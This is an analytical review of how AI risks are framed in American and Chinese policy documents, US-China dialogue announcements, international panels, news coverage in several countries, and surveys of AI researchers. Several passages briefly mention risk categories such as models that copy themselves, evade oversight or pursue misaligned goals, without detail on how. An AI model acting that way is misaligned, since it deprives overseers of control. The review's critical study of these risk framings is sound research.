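Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground between American and Chinese documents. In April 2024, they collected 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese. They read these in the original languages and marked 430 relevant passages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each side tells readers at home.

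Siddiqui and colleagues found strong agreement on two risks, unreliable systems and too little openness towards users. They found moderate agreement on bias, weak cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions or that nobody can explain. They rated agreement on privacy as weak, although *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* lists privacy as a shared risk. The two results are compatible because the taxonomy records whether a document names a risk, while Siddiqui and colleagues judged whether both sides understand it in the same way.

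For example, CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, tested models for output about hazardous chemicals but at first filed this under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order asked how much AI adds to what a would-be chemical attacker could already find on the internet. A content test checks whether a model produces forbidden text, but answering the order's question takes a very different experiment, in which researchers compare how close people get to a weapon with and without the model.

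The documents also differ on loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese texts about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but much more discussion of this in the American texts.

Some of these differences may come from who wrote the documents. Nearly half of the Chinese passages come from companies, compared with 12 percent of the American ones. The American executive branch supplied 85 percent of the American passages, many of them from the order that Trump later rescinded. The study is therefore partly comparing Chinese companies with the Biden White House. Siddiqui and colleagues didn't calculate how often independent readers agreed on the coding, although two authors rated each overlap separately and then settled their disagreements.

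Joint international statements describe risks differently from China's domestic documents. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". (The Safe AI Forum, where Siddiqui works, organises these dialogues.) This could mean that Chinese writers stress extreme risks more to foreign readers than to domestic ones, but these scientists didn't write the domestic documents, so the difference could also come from who was writing. The Bletchley Declaration is a better comparison because the Chinese government signed it, though its wording is milder than the scientists' statement.

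There is also evidence against a neat split between foreign and domestic readers. Just before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, described AI safety risks as "increasingly apparent" and as a challenge China shares with the United States, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

### One dialogue, two names

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on AI. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise almost identical. In both, the governments promise a channel for reporting incidents and an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

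Trump and Xi agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI", according to an American fact sheet cited in Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

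Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name for the dialogue with China doesn't necessarily signal a commitment to discuss machines that outthink humanity. Some publications have adopted his term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, kept it in quotation marks. In November, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the U.S. government-funded VOA, mostly used "SI" and explained that people commonly call it AI. Mentions of superintelligence in American documents will surge in late 2026, and much of the increase will come from this change in vocabulary.

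The governments' priorities differ more than the two announcements do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China's foreign ministry spokesman spoke of AI that benefits everyone and of a central role for the United Nations. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, had suggested in May that the two countries share information about AI's effects on society, such as on youth employment.

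Non-state actors are a convenient danger for two rivals to discuss because neither has to accuse the other. In the same report, Bessent said he wanted "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", and the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale". An earlier American order restricting investment abroad named as a danger AI that would improve the cyber capabilities of "countries of concern". A hostile state with a capable model is at least as dangerous as a criminal with one, but it is awkward to put that danger on an agenda the state has to approve.

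Outside advisers also choose topics based on what the two governments could usefully discuss. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that US-China talks cover cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Sun also wanted chip exports kept for separate meetings. The resulting list of topics therefore doesn't rank the risks by severity.

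When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their governments again gave different accounts. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua reported only that Xi had called on the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA noted that no written statement included the military agreement.

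In *AI's greatest risk*, an Inquirer column that first ran in *China Daily*, a Tsinghua associate professor sees such differences as central and argues that governments compete to define AI risk. In the professor's view, the American focus on "frontier models" makes American companies essential partners in controlling the danger, European talk of "trustworthy AI" extends Europe's regulatory expertise, and China's description of safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

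The column is persuasive about why governments like certain words, but it goes too far in claiming that they construct the narrative first and then deduce the technical threats from it. An agent that breaks into a hospital's records has done so however a government defines the risk. The three national styles are also less distinct than the column suggests, since EU law covers models that copy themselves and Trump's officials have avoided the language of safety.

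### Panels with wider membership

The International AI Safety Report could make official accounts of AI risk less dependent on any one government. It grew out of the Bletchley summit, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 30 countries, including China, India, Kenya and Brazil, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Panel members comment on drafts, but the expert writers have the final say, so no government can remove a risk from the report.

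The first full edition, from January 2025, covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks include environmental damage and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, neither of which is mentioned in Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act. The wide panel may not be the reason for this difference, since *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks*, which covers 86 academic papers in English, also lists environmental harm, along with concentrated power and economic disruption. Literature reviews can list more risks than regulators can, because regulators have to enforce what they list.

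The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, a limit most research groups could not meet. But the governments that created the panel limited its scope to non-military uses of AI, so its members can't assess the danger that Bessent said Trump and Xi had discussed in Shenzhen.

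### Global South governments

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) criticised the fact that most proposals for governing catastrophic AI risks dealt with the United States, China and Europe, as if other governments could do little. They argued that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore, which they count as part of the Global South despite its wealth, could have a good deal of influence.

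Part of their argument is about how companies build AI. Developers may train powerful models in data centres in these countries, where local law would apply. India, for example, had already built 18 supercomputers through a national programme. Companies also hire people in these countries to rate models' answers, and use the ratings in further training. Local developers could also take a powerful, openly released model and adapt it in dangerous ways. Each point is conditional. If companies train their most capable models elsewhere, for example, local control over data centres matters much less.

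Abungu and colleagues also point out that these governments have changed international rules before by promoting a particular narrative. In climate talks they argued that cutting carbon would slow their growth, and in patent disputes that public health should come first. Abungu and colleagues raise the possibility that the same governments might resist limits on highly capable AI if they came to see it as essential to their development.

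Since then, India has hosted a global summit centred on development, which is fairly close to the narrative Abungu and colleagues asked about. The UN panel also gives scientists from more countries a formal role. But the incident channel, perhaps the most practical measure against a fast-moving AI accident, includes only the United States and China. Governments in the Global South have gained more influence over what international meetings discuss than over how anyone would handle a catastrophe.

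The paper is evidence against a simple link between an author's background and the risks she studies. All three authors worked at the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI governance. They were writing for people who worry about catastrophe and had overlooked most of the world. They assume that these readers already find an AI catastrophe plausible, and they acknowledge but set aside the other ways AI will harm communities in the Global South.

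### Writing for a reader or under one

A writer who recommends a remedy that her reader can carry out could still have recommended another. The reader controls her if he can punish her, stop paying her or change her text. The Trump administration clearly exercised control when it told NIST which risks to delete, but other evidence is harder to interpret.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* reports that DeepSeek's terms for its online services, which it offers in China, cover all eight groups of legal and rights-related risks. DeepSeek's licence for a downloadable model explicitly covers two. Chinese regulation could explain the difference, but so could the fact that a company can't monitor people who run a model on their own computers. The second explanation fits Meta less well, because Meta's licence for downloadable models is more detailed than the terms for its own AI service.

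Siddiqui and colleagues report that in 2024 TC260, a Chinese standards committee, added the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons to a safety standard, and then removed it from a later draft. The drafts don't show why. An official may have objected, or the committee may have decided that the subject belonged in another document.

Evidence about funders is also indirect. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 recruitment notice in which Open Philanthropy said it preferred candidates for its AI policy jobs who specialised in the United States, the EU, Britain or China. A young researcher could reasonably conclude that expertise on Kenya or Brazil would be less valued. But a hiring preference is not a condition on a grant, and Open Philanthropy had an obvious reason to focus on the places where companies build the most capable models.

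Researchers may also adopt a government's categories voluntarily. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks* took some of its search terms from the AI Act and used the Act's definitions and examples to organise its findings. It was meant to help the officials who had to produce guidance for companies by May 2025. But its 13 categories include large-scale harm to animals and the creation of AI systems that can suffer, neither of which appears in the Act's definition or examples.

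## Do news media in different countries emphasise different AI risks?

Journalists can report a risk that no regulator has the power to reduce, so news coverage is a useful comparison with the official lists in the previous section. It also reaches people who don't read government frameworks. If where people live strongly affects which AI failures they notice, newspapers in Lagos, Delhi and New York should emphasise different ones.

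Allaham and colleagues compared the AI risks emphasised in 42,853 English-language news articles from 27 countries. The same two kinds of risk were the top two in every region, and most differences were further down the ranking.

### From a million links to six categories

The researchers searched GDELT, a database that tracks news around the world, for 41 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "predictive policing". This gave them links to 1,218,058 articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only articles from national English-language news outlets with a usable rating of political leaning from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which left 163,314. Their software could retrieve the text of only 26 percent of these, because the rest were behind paywalls or no longer online.

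GPT-4o, a language model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers then sorted 1,060 randomly chosen summaries by hand, starting with 16 categories from the policy-based AIR taxonomy described in the previous section. For summaries that didn't fit, they added 16 new categories, including existential risk, environmental harm, authoritarian use of AI, over-reliance, and the loss of human qualities such as creativity.

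About 41 percent of the summaries that the two coders thought described a real harm (391 of 963) fall into the new categories, so journalists write a good deal about harms that the policies don't name. Some of the gap comes from how the categories are labelled. For example, "disruption of service" is a new category, although the existing security category already covered attacks that make a system unavailable. The gap is also between news and policy rather than between rich and poor countries, since 43 percent of the collected articles came from the United States.

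GPT-4o then sorted all 47,731 summaries. Allaham and colleagues merged the categories into 12 and reported detailed results for six:

- Societal risks, such as lost jobs, deception and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent of the 16,312 articles.
- Legal and rights-related risks, mainly privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 percent.
- Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health, appeared in 14.2 percent.
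- Content safety risks, such as sexual deepfakes and hate speech, appeared in 8.3 percent.
- Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent.
- Environmental risks appeared in 1.9 percent.

One article could count in several categories.

### How similar were the regions?

| Region | Articles collected | Largest source | Societal risks | Other notable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,693 | Nigeria, 55% | 55.6% | Lowest share for existential risk |
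| Asia | 10,413 | India, 48% | 48.6% | Legal and rights-related risks low, at 29.5% |
| Europe | 7,081 | United Kingdom, 68% | 52.2% | Existential risk at 9.0%, content safety at 11.5% |
| Middle East | 1,488 | Israel, 92% | 43.0% | Content safety third, at 15.6% |
| North America | 20,322 | United States, 91% | 50.9% | Existential risk at 6.7% |
| Oceania | 1,842 | Australia, 65% | 50.2% | Legal and rights-related risks highest, at 38.3% |

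News media in all six regions emphasised societal risks most and legal and rights-related risks second, which counts against a strong effect of geography. Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared ideas of what is newsworthy, or the technology industry's influence on reporters, could make English-language coverage similar across regions.

The categories are also so broad that they could hide differences between countries. A Nigerian story about lost call-centre jobs and an American one about a faked campaign video would both count as societal. Worldwide, economic harm appeared in 25.3 percent of the articles and deception in 18.5 percent, but the regional results don't separate the two.

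Lower in the rankings, content safety outranked cognitive risks only in the Middle East. Existential risk had its highest share in Europe and nearly as high a share in the Middle East. Allaham and colleagues write that existential risk ranked fourth in Europe and fifth elsewhere, but in their own European figures it ranks below content safety.

The regional samples cover only parts of the regions they are named after. Britain and Ireland supplied 87 percent of the European articles. The Middle East sample covers only Israel and Turkey, with no Arab countries, and Latin America is not included. The African articles come from four countries. If the usual 38 percent of them described a harm, the African results rest on about 640 articles. The sampling error is then around four percentage points either way, while Africa's lead over North America on societal risks is less than five points.

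Coverage of existential risk varied about as much by political leaning as by region. Right-biased outlets mentioned it in 9.1 percent of their articles and left-biased outlets in 6.8 percent, the same gap as between Europe and North America. Some of the political results are too unreliable to use. Right-biased outlets in Oceania reportedly covered existential risk in 23.1 percent of their articles and societal risks in 61.5 percent, which would correspond to just 3 and 8 articles out of 13.

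### Errors and missing categories

Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o's sorting against the 1,060 summaries that they had sorted by hand, using the F1 score. This combines precision and recall, the two measures that ETO reported for its classifier:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For existential risk, precision was 0.75 and recall was 0.95, so F1 was 0.84. The macro F1, which averages all categories and weights rare and common ones equally, was 0.60, which is poor. The six retained categories had an average F1 of 0.77.

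They kept the categories with a recall of at least 0.70. This rule favours categories that the model applied broadly, even if it was often wrong. GPT-4o found 36 of the 38 summaries about existential risk but gave the same label to about 12 others. If it made errors at that rate throughout, the true share of existential risk would be closer to 6 percent than 7. The model also recognised only about 5 of the 97 summaries that described no harm and labelled the others as some kind of risk.

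The instructions to the model, as printed in the appendix, define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, in nearly the same words as the category for ethical risks. This may be a copying mistake in the appendix. If the model did receive that text, the high recall suggests that it relied mostly on the category's name, but it may have counted some stories about unequal access as stories about extinction.

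The six dropped categories matter more for comparing regions. One of them, system and operational risks, was the third largest category, with twice as many summaries as cognitive risks. In the hospital case from the first section, the six hours without patient records would probably belong there. The dropped categories also included unequal access to AI and the concentration of AI in a few companies or countries. Critics who think that the Global South faces different dangers usually mean these. The finding that regions resemble one another therefore excludes the risks on which they seem most likely to differ.

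### Six countries, and a divided American press

The same team later compared six countries, with better sorting, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier taxonomies. GPT-4o's sorting had a macro F1 of 0.90 on 300 hand-sorted summaries. The study covered the same period and used the same news database as before, so it is not an independent replication. The table gives the share of articles about harm that mentioned each of five categories.

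| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental | Misuse | Discrimination and toxicity | AI system safety | Privacy and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 20.1% | 14.4% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.9% | 15.4% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 20.5% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
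| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 15.0% |

With these categories, the most covered risk is no longer the same in every country. Socioeconomic and environmental harm leads in the United States and South Africa, and misuse leads in the other four. In Britain, misuse leads by only 25 articles out of 2,114, so it would be rash to conclude, as Allaham and colleagues do, that Britain considers it the most important risk. But misuse gets more attention in Britain and Australia than in the United States. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, cites earlier research that found a similar pattern, in which British and Australian coverage of generative AI concentrated on regulation and security and American coverage on business.

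The "AI system safety" column is a poor measure of fear of losing control of AI, because it covers AI that works badly or that nobody can explain as well as AI that pursues its own goals.

The Israeli and South African figures each depend heavily on one newspaper. The *Jerusalem Post* published 71 percent of the Israeli articles, and the *Daily Maverick* published 72 percent of the South African ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the history of apartheid could explain the attention to discrimination in South Africa. That is possible, but with 206 articles the sampling error is about six points, which could account for the whole difference from the United States. South Africa's high figure for socioeconomic harm is less likely to be due to chance, though it may reflect one newspaper's editorial focus.

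Allaham and colleagues used chi-square tests, which show whether differences are larger than chance would usually produce. Countries differed significantly in every category except privacy and security. With thousands of articles, however, even a small difference can be significant. A simple measure of size, Cramér's V, is the square root of the chi-square value divided by the number of articles. It runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one. The published test results allow a comparison between a country's effect and the effect of an American outlet's political leaning:

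| Category | Between six countries | Between political leanings in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Misuse | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 0.05 | 0.12 |

All of these figures are small. For misuse and discrimination, an American outlet's political leaning predicts its coverage better than country does across outlets from all six countries. The comparison is rough because American articles make up 64 percent of the sample, which limits how large the country figures can be.

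Outlets with opposite politics also covered different problems within the same risk category. American right-biased outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity in 36.1 percent of their articles, compared with 24.9 percent for left-biased outlets. The right-biased outlets' examples included Google's Gemini model depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour, and chatbots trained to favour the left. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about police who arrested a woman eight months pregnant after facial recognition wrongly matched her to a carjacker. On system safety, right-biased outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, and left-biased ones about chatbots with weak safeguards.

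Newspapers in two countries could devote the same percentage of their AI risk coverage to discrimination but disagree about who suffers it. Counting categories would miss that difference, so someone has to read the articles.

### Caution about AI, or gloomy news in general?

Both studies started from articles that already described a harm, so they can't show how cautious a country's coverage is overall. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) measured this for North America, China, India and the Middle East, using 8,924 articles about AI published by 12 English-language outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models stated the moral of each article and reduced it to a few keywords. The morals of North American articles leaned towards scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, while development, prosperity and cooperation were more common in the other regions.

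North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman controlled for each article's tone (negative, neutral or positive), the gap shrank to 5.0 points. They conclude that much of the caution comes from a general habit of negative reporting rather than particular concern about AI.

Holding tone constant probably removes too much, including some of the concern about AI, since an article that warns about AI is usually negative because of the warning.

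Their other comparison is more convincing. It uses 4,000 articles that turned up in the search but weren't about AI (some only mentioned it, and others matched by accident, as with "Air India"). Among these, 41 percent of North American articles were negative, compared with 15 to 25 percent in the other regions. Among articles about AI, 33 percent were negative in North America and 13 to 15 percent elsewhere. North American news was therefore more negative by a similar margin whether or not it was about AI, and its AI articles were less negative than its other articles.

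A count of alarming stories would therefore exaggerate how much more Americans worry about AI than people in India or China do. The Chinese articles are also in English and were probably written mainly for foreign readers.

### Portuguese-language news

None of these three studies covers Brazil. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, analysed 3,560 Portuguese-language articles published by 13 popular outlets between July 2023 and February 2024. They used software to group articles that used similar words, then read the ten most typical articles in each group to identify its topic.

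Economic topics made up 44 percent of the articles, and the largest single topic, AI at work, accounted for 31 percent. Many of those articles were about new kinds of job and how to use AI in existing ones, while job losses were less prominent. Another 23 percent were about products such as phones and chatbots. Only 26 percent fell under society, where the main worries were deepfakes and election integrity. No group was about extinction or loss of control, although this method would miss a theme that many articles mentioned only in passing.

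This differs from the English-language results mainly because Hernandes and Corsi included articles that mention no harm. Readers of British or American news would recognise the concern about elections and deepfakes. Some of it may have come from those countries' outlets, since the most frequent four-word phrase in the Brazilian articles was "The New York Times". Several of those articles were about the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, but others were its own reporting that Brazilian outlets had licensed or cited. In a count by country of publication, these would be Brazilian articles.

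Hernandes and Corsi found that companies were very prominent in the coverage and think corporate agendas strongly influence it. They also note that Brazilian newsrooms have cut staff since the 2010s and that specialist reporters are expensive, so a generalist may have little time to question a press release. On this account, the owner's budget has more effect than nationality on which AI failures get reported.

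### What readers worry about

News coverage does not reliably reflect public opinion. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* describes a study of 37 markets in 2025 by Carma, a media-monitoring company. Chief executives were the most visible commentators on AI and the most consistently positive. Audiences cared most about safety, preventing misuse and cybersecurity, which the coverage underplayed.

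Carma also found that European media were more cautious than media in the Americas, Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Piper and Pearman didn't study Europe, and Carma combined North and Latin America, which may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Brazilian coverage like that in Hernandes and Corsi's sample would make coverage in the Americas look more positive overall.

Carma, a commercial source, found that the public was most favourable to AI in Saudi Arabia, China, Brazil and India. People can welcome AI and still worry about fraud, so this doesn't show which failures they fear. A survey that asked people in each country the same questions about specific harms would be much better evidence.

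### A review with sharper contrasts

Some writers describe much larger regional differences. In *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, Frimpong (2024) concludes from a review of English-language literature that Western countries emphasise privacy, surveillance and ethics, while Africa and Asia focus on technological dependency, state control, and social and economic problems such as job losses.

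The news data support parts of this. Existential risk, which Frimpong lists among Western worries, had its lowest share in African coverage, and socioeconomic harm had its highest share in South Africa. But privacy is a bad example of a Western concern, because it was the only category in the six-country study without a significant difference between countries, and its share was slightly higher in India and South Africa than in the United States. Frimpong is also inconsistent about job losses, presenting them as a typical African and Asian concern in one place and a typical Western one in another.

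He includes no survey or news data of his own. He reports selecting 150 studies from 1,700 records, but he lists only 33 references, and readers must ask him for the rest. Some of the 33 can't support the claims he cites them for. He cites a report on American attitudes for the claim that people fear AI less in societies where they trust institutions, but a report on Americans can't show how societies differ. He cites an article on marine conservation for the need to adapt AI policy to local conditions. Much of what he says about African fears comes from two decolonial works opposing the colonisation of Africa by algorithms, which give arguments about what Africans have reason to fear but no data on how many Africans fear it.

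Frimpong may still be right about dependency. The 27-country study can't settle this because GPT-4o sorted some categories, including concentration of power and unequal access to AI, too inaccurately for Allaham and colleagues to compare them.

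## Do AI researchers share the priorities of the best-known risk narratives?

AI researchers may worry about different risks from those in the news. Surveys of these researchers seem to contradict one another. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), social scientists at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers which one thing about AI worried them most, and about 3 percent named existential risk. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes another survey, in which 51 percent of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10 percent or more.

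Both results can be true, because someone can give a disaster a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about harm that is already happening. As a group, the researchers in these surveys worry more about misuse and false information than about losing control of AI, but many find the existential risk narrative plausible.

### Naming one worry

O'Donovan and colleagues listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 they emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these people, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25 percent in the United States, 11 percent in the United Kingdom and 8 percent in China. About 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations.

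The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by careless or inappropriate use at 9.9 percent, misinformation at 8.8 percent and job losses at 7.1 percent. Bias accounted for 4.5 percent, alignment and control for 4.0 percent, concentrated power for 3.9 percent and existential risk for 3.4 percent.

These figures depend partly on how the team sorted the answers. It assigned 3,718 written replies to 51 categories, with up to three categories per reply, so the percentages add up to about 137. Fears about powerful AI are split among existential risk, alignment and control, "advanced AI" and disempowerment, which together account for at most 10.4 percent of replies, about the same as malicious use. But other worries can be combined too, and nearly 25 percent of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Losing control of AI is a minority worry under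 either grouping, though the 3 percent figure understates it.

Researchers' worries also varied with what they expected from the technology. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 5 percent worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who thought it wasn't. Hype worried 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. This is consistent with the podcast study described earlier, in which people who disagreed about extinction mostly had different forecasts.

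O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The question about worries can't establish that, because a person who names fraud may also expect superintelligence. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 percent disagreed, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that AI is normal technology. But the team didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have been thinking of a fairly modest system.

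### The Delphi panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. A team from the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, but 79 percent were from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though the team says the bank had no influence on the analysis.

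The experts rated 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy.

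They did this under two assumptions. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations", they take cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
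| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The order means little because the average severity scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, and the intervals in the table overlap. Thirteen other risks also had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

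The "dangerous capabilities" category covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or the system's own goals. It is therefore broader than loss of control, though the two are easily confused. AI misalignment, the risk closest to the takeover stories, was a separate category with about a 17 percent chance of catastrophe.

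The threshold for a catastrophe is also far below extinction. A loss of $100 billion, about $12 for every person alive, is enough. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. An expert who expects one enormous cyberattack could therefore give a high figure without believing humanity is in danger.

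Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts, power centralisation by 23.5 percent, and disinformation and surveillance by 22.1 percent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with "loss of consensus reality", in which people no longer share a common set of facts. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th by severity.

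This list is much closer to the worries in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, where malicious use came first and misinformation third. The change in the question may not be the only reason, since experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, while everyone could choose their main concerns from all 24 risks.

### Probabilities from AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and appeared as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The group collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

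In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion could move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

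Researchers also disagree strongly, which the median doesn't show. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, in which a quarter of researchers gave estimates of 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. He takes this as a sign that the field can't agree on anything.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey ranked specific dangers much as O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents did. According to Portfolio, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 77 percent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. About 70 percent were that concerned about authoritarian control, growing inequality and dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools. Only 46 percent were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

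The respondents whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent also worried more about false information than about misaligned AI. The surveys seem to conflict mostly because they asked different questions.

Small changes in a survey question can change the answers considerably. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be automated. The two events sound nearly the same, but the estimates for a 50 percent chance were 2042 for the first question and 2098 for the second.

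### Who answered, and when

To join the Delphi panel, people needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to work on AI risk or governance. O'Donovan and colleagues invited anyone who had recently written an AI paper, including scientists who only use AI as a tool. People who choose to study a danger probably consider it more serious than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that experts may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

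Some of the panel also volunteered. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people whom they found in a database or whom other participants recommended, and 163 of them completed the survey. Up to 109 of the 272 panelists, or two in five, therefore came through a public self-nomination form or the team's professional networks.

Volunteers can differ greatly from the people a survey is supposed to represent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of AI Impacts' extinction question to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend, though the audience were not all AI researchers, the wording differed slightly, and the surveys were more than two years apart.

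Selection can also favour optimists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people with high hopes for their own field.

The surveys' dates also matter, because AI changed a good deal between the summer of 2024, when O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey, and late 2025, when the Delphi panel met. None of these surveys measures opinion in late 2026. That November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34 percent preferred slower progress and 34 percent preferred faster progress. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys may also have reached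 different kinds of researcher.

### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' approach as well as its results. They say that its 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, that asking for probabilities conceals how uncertain and divided researchers are, and that the survey did not allow for other ways of thinking about risk.

Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, responds to common criticisms in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*. She agrees that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, but argues that they are still useful because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The complaint about other kinds of risk is weaker, since half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

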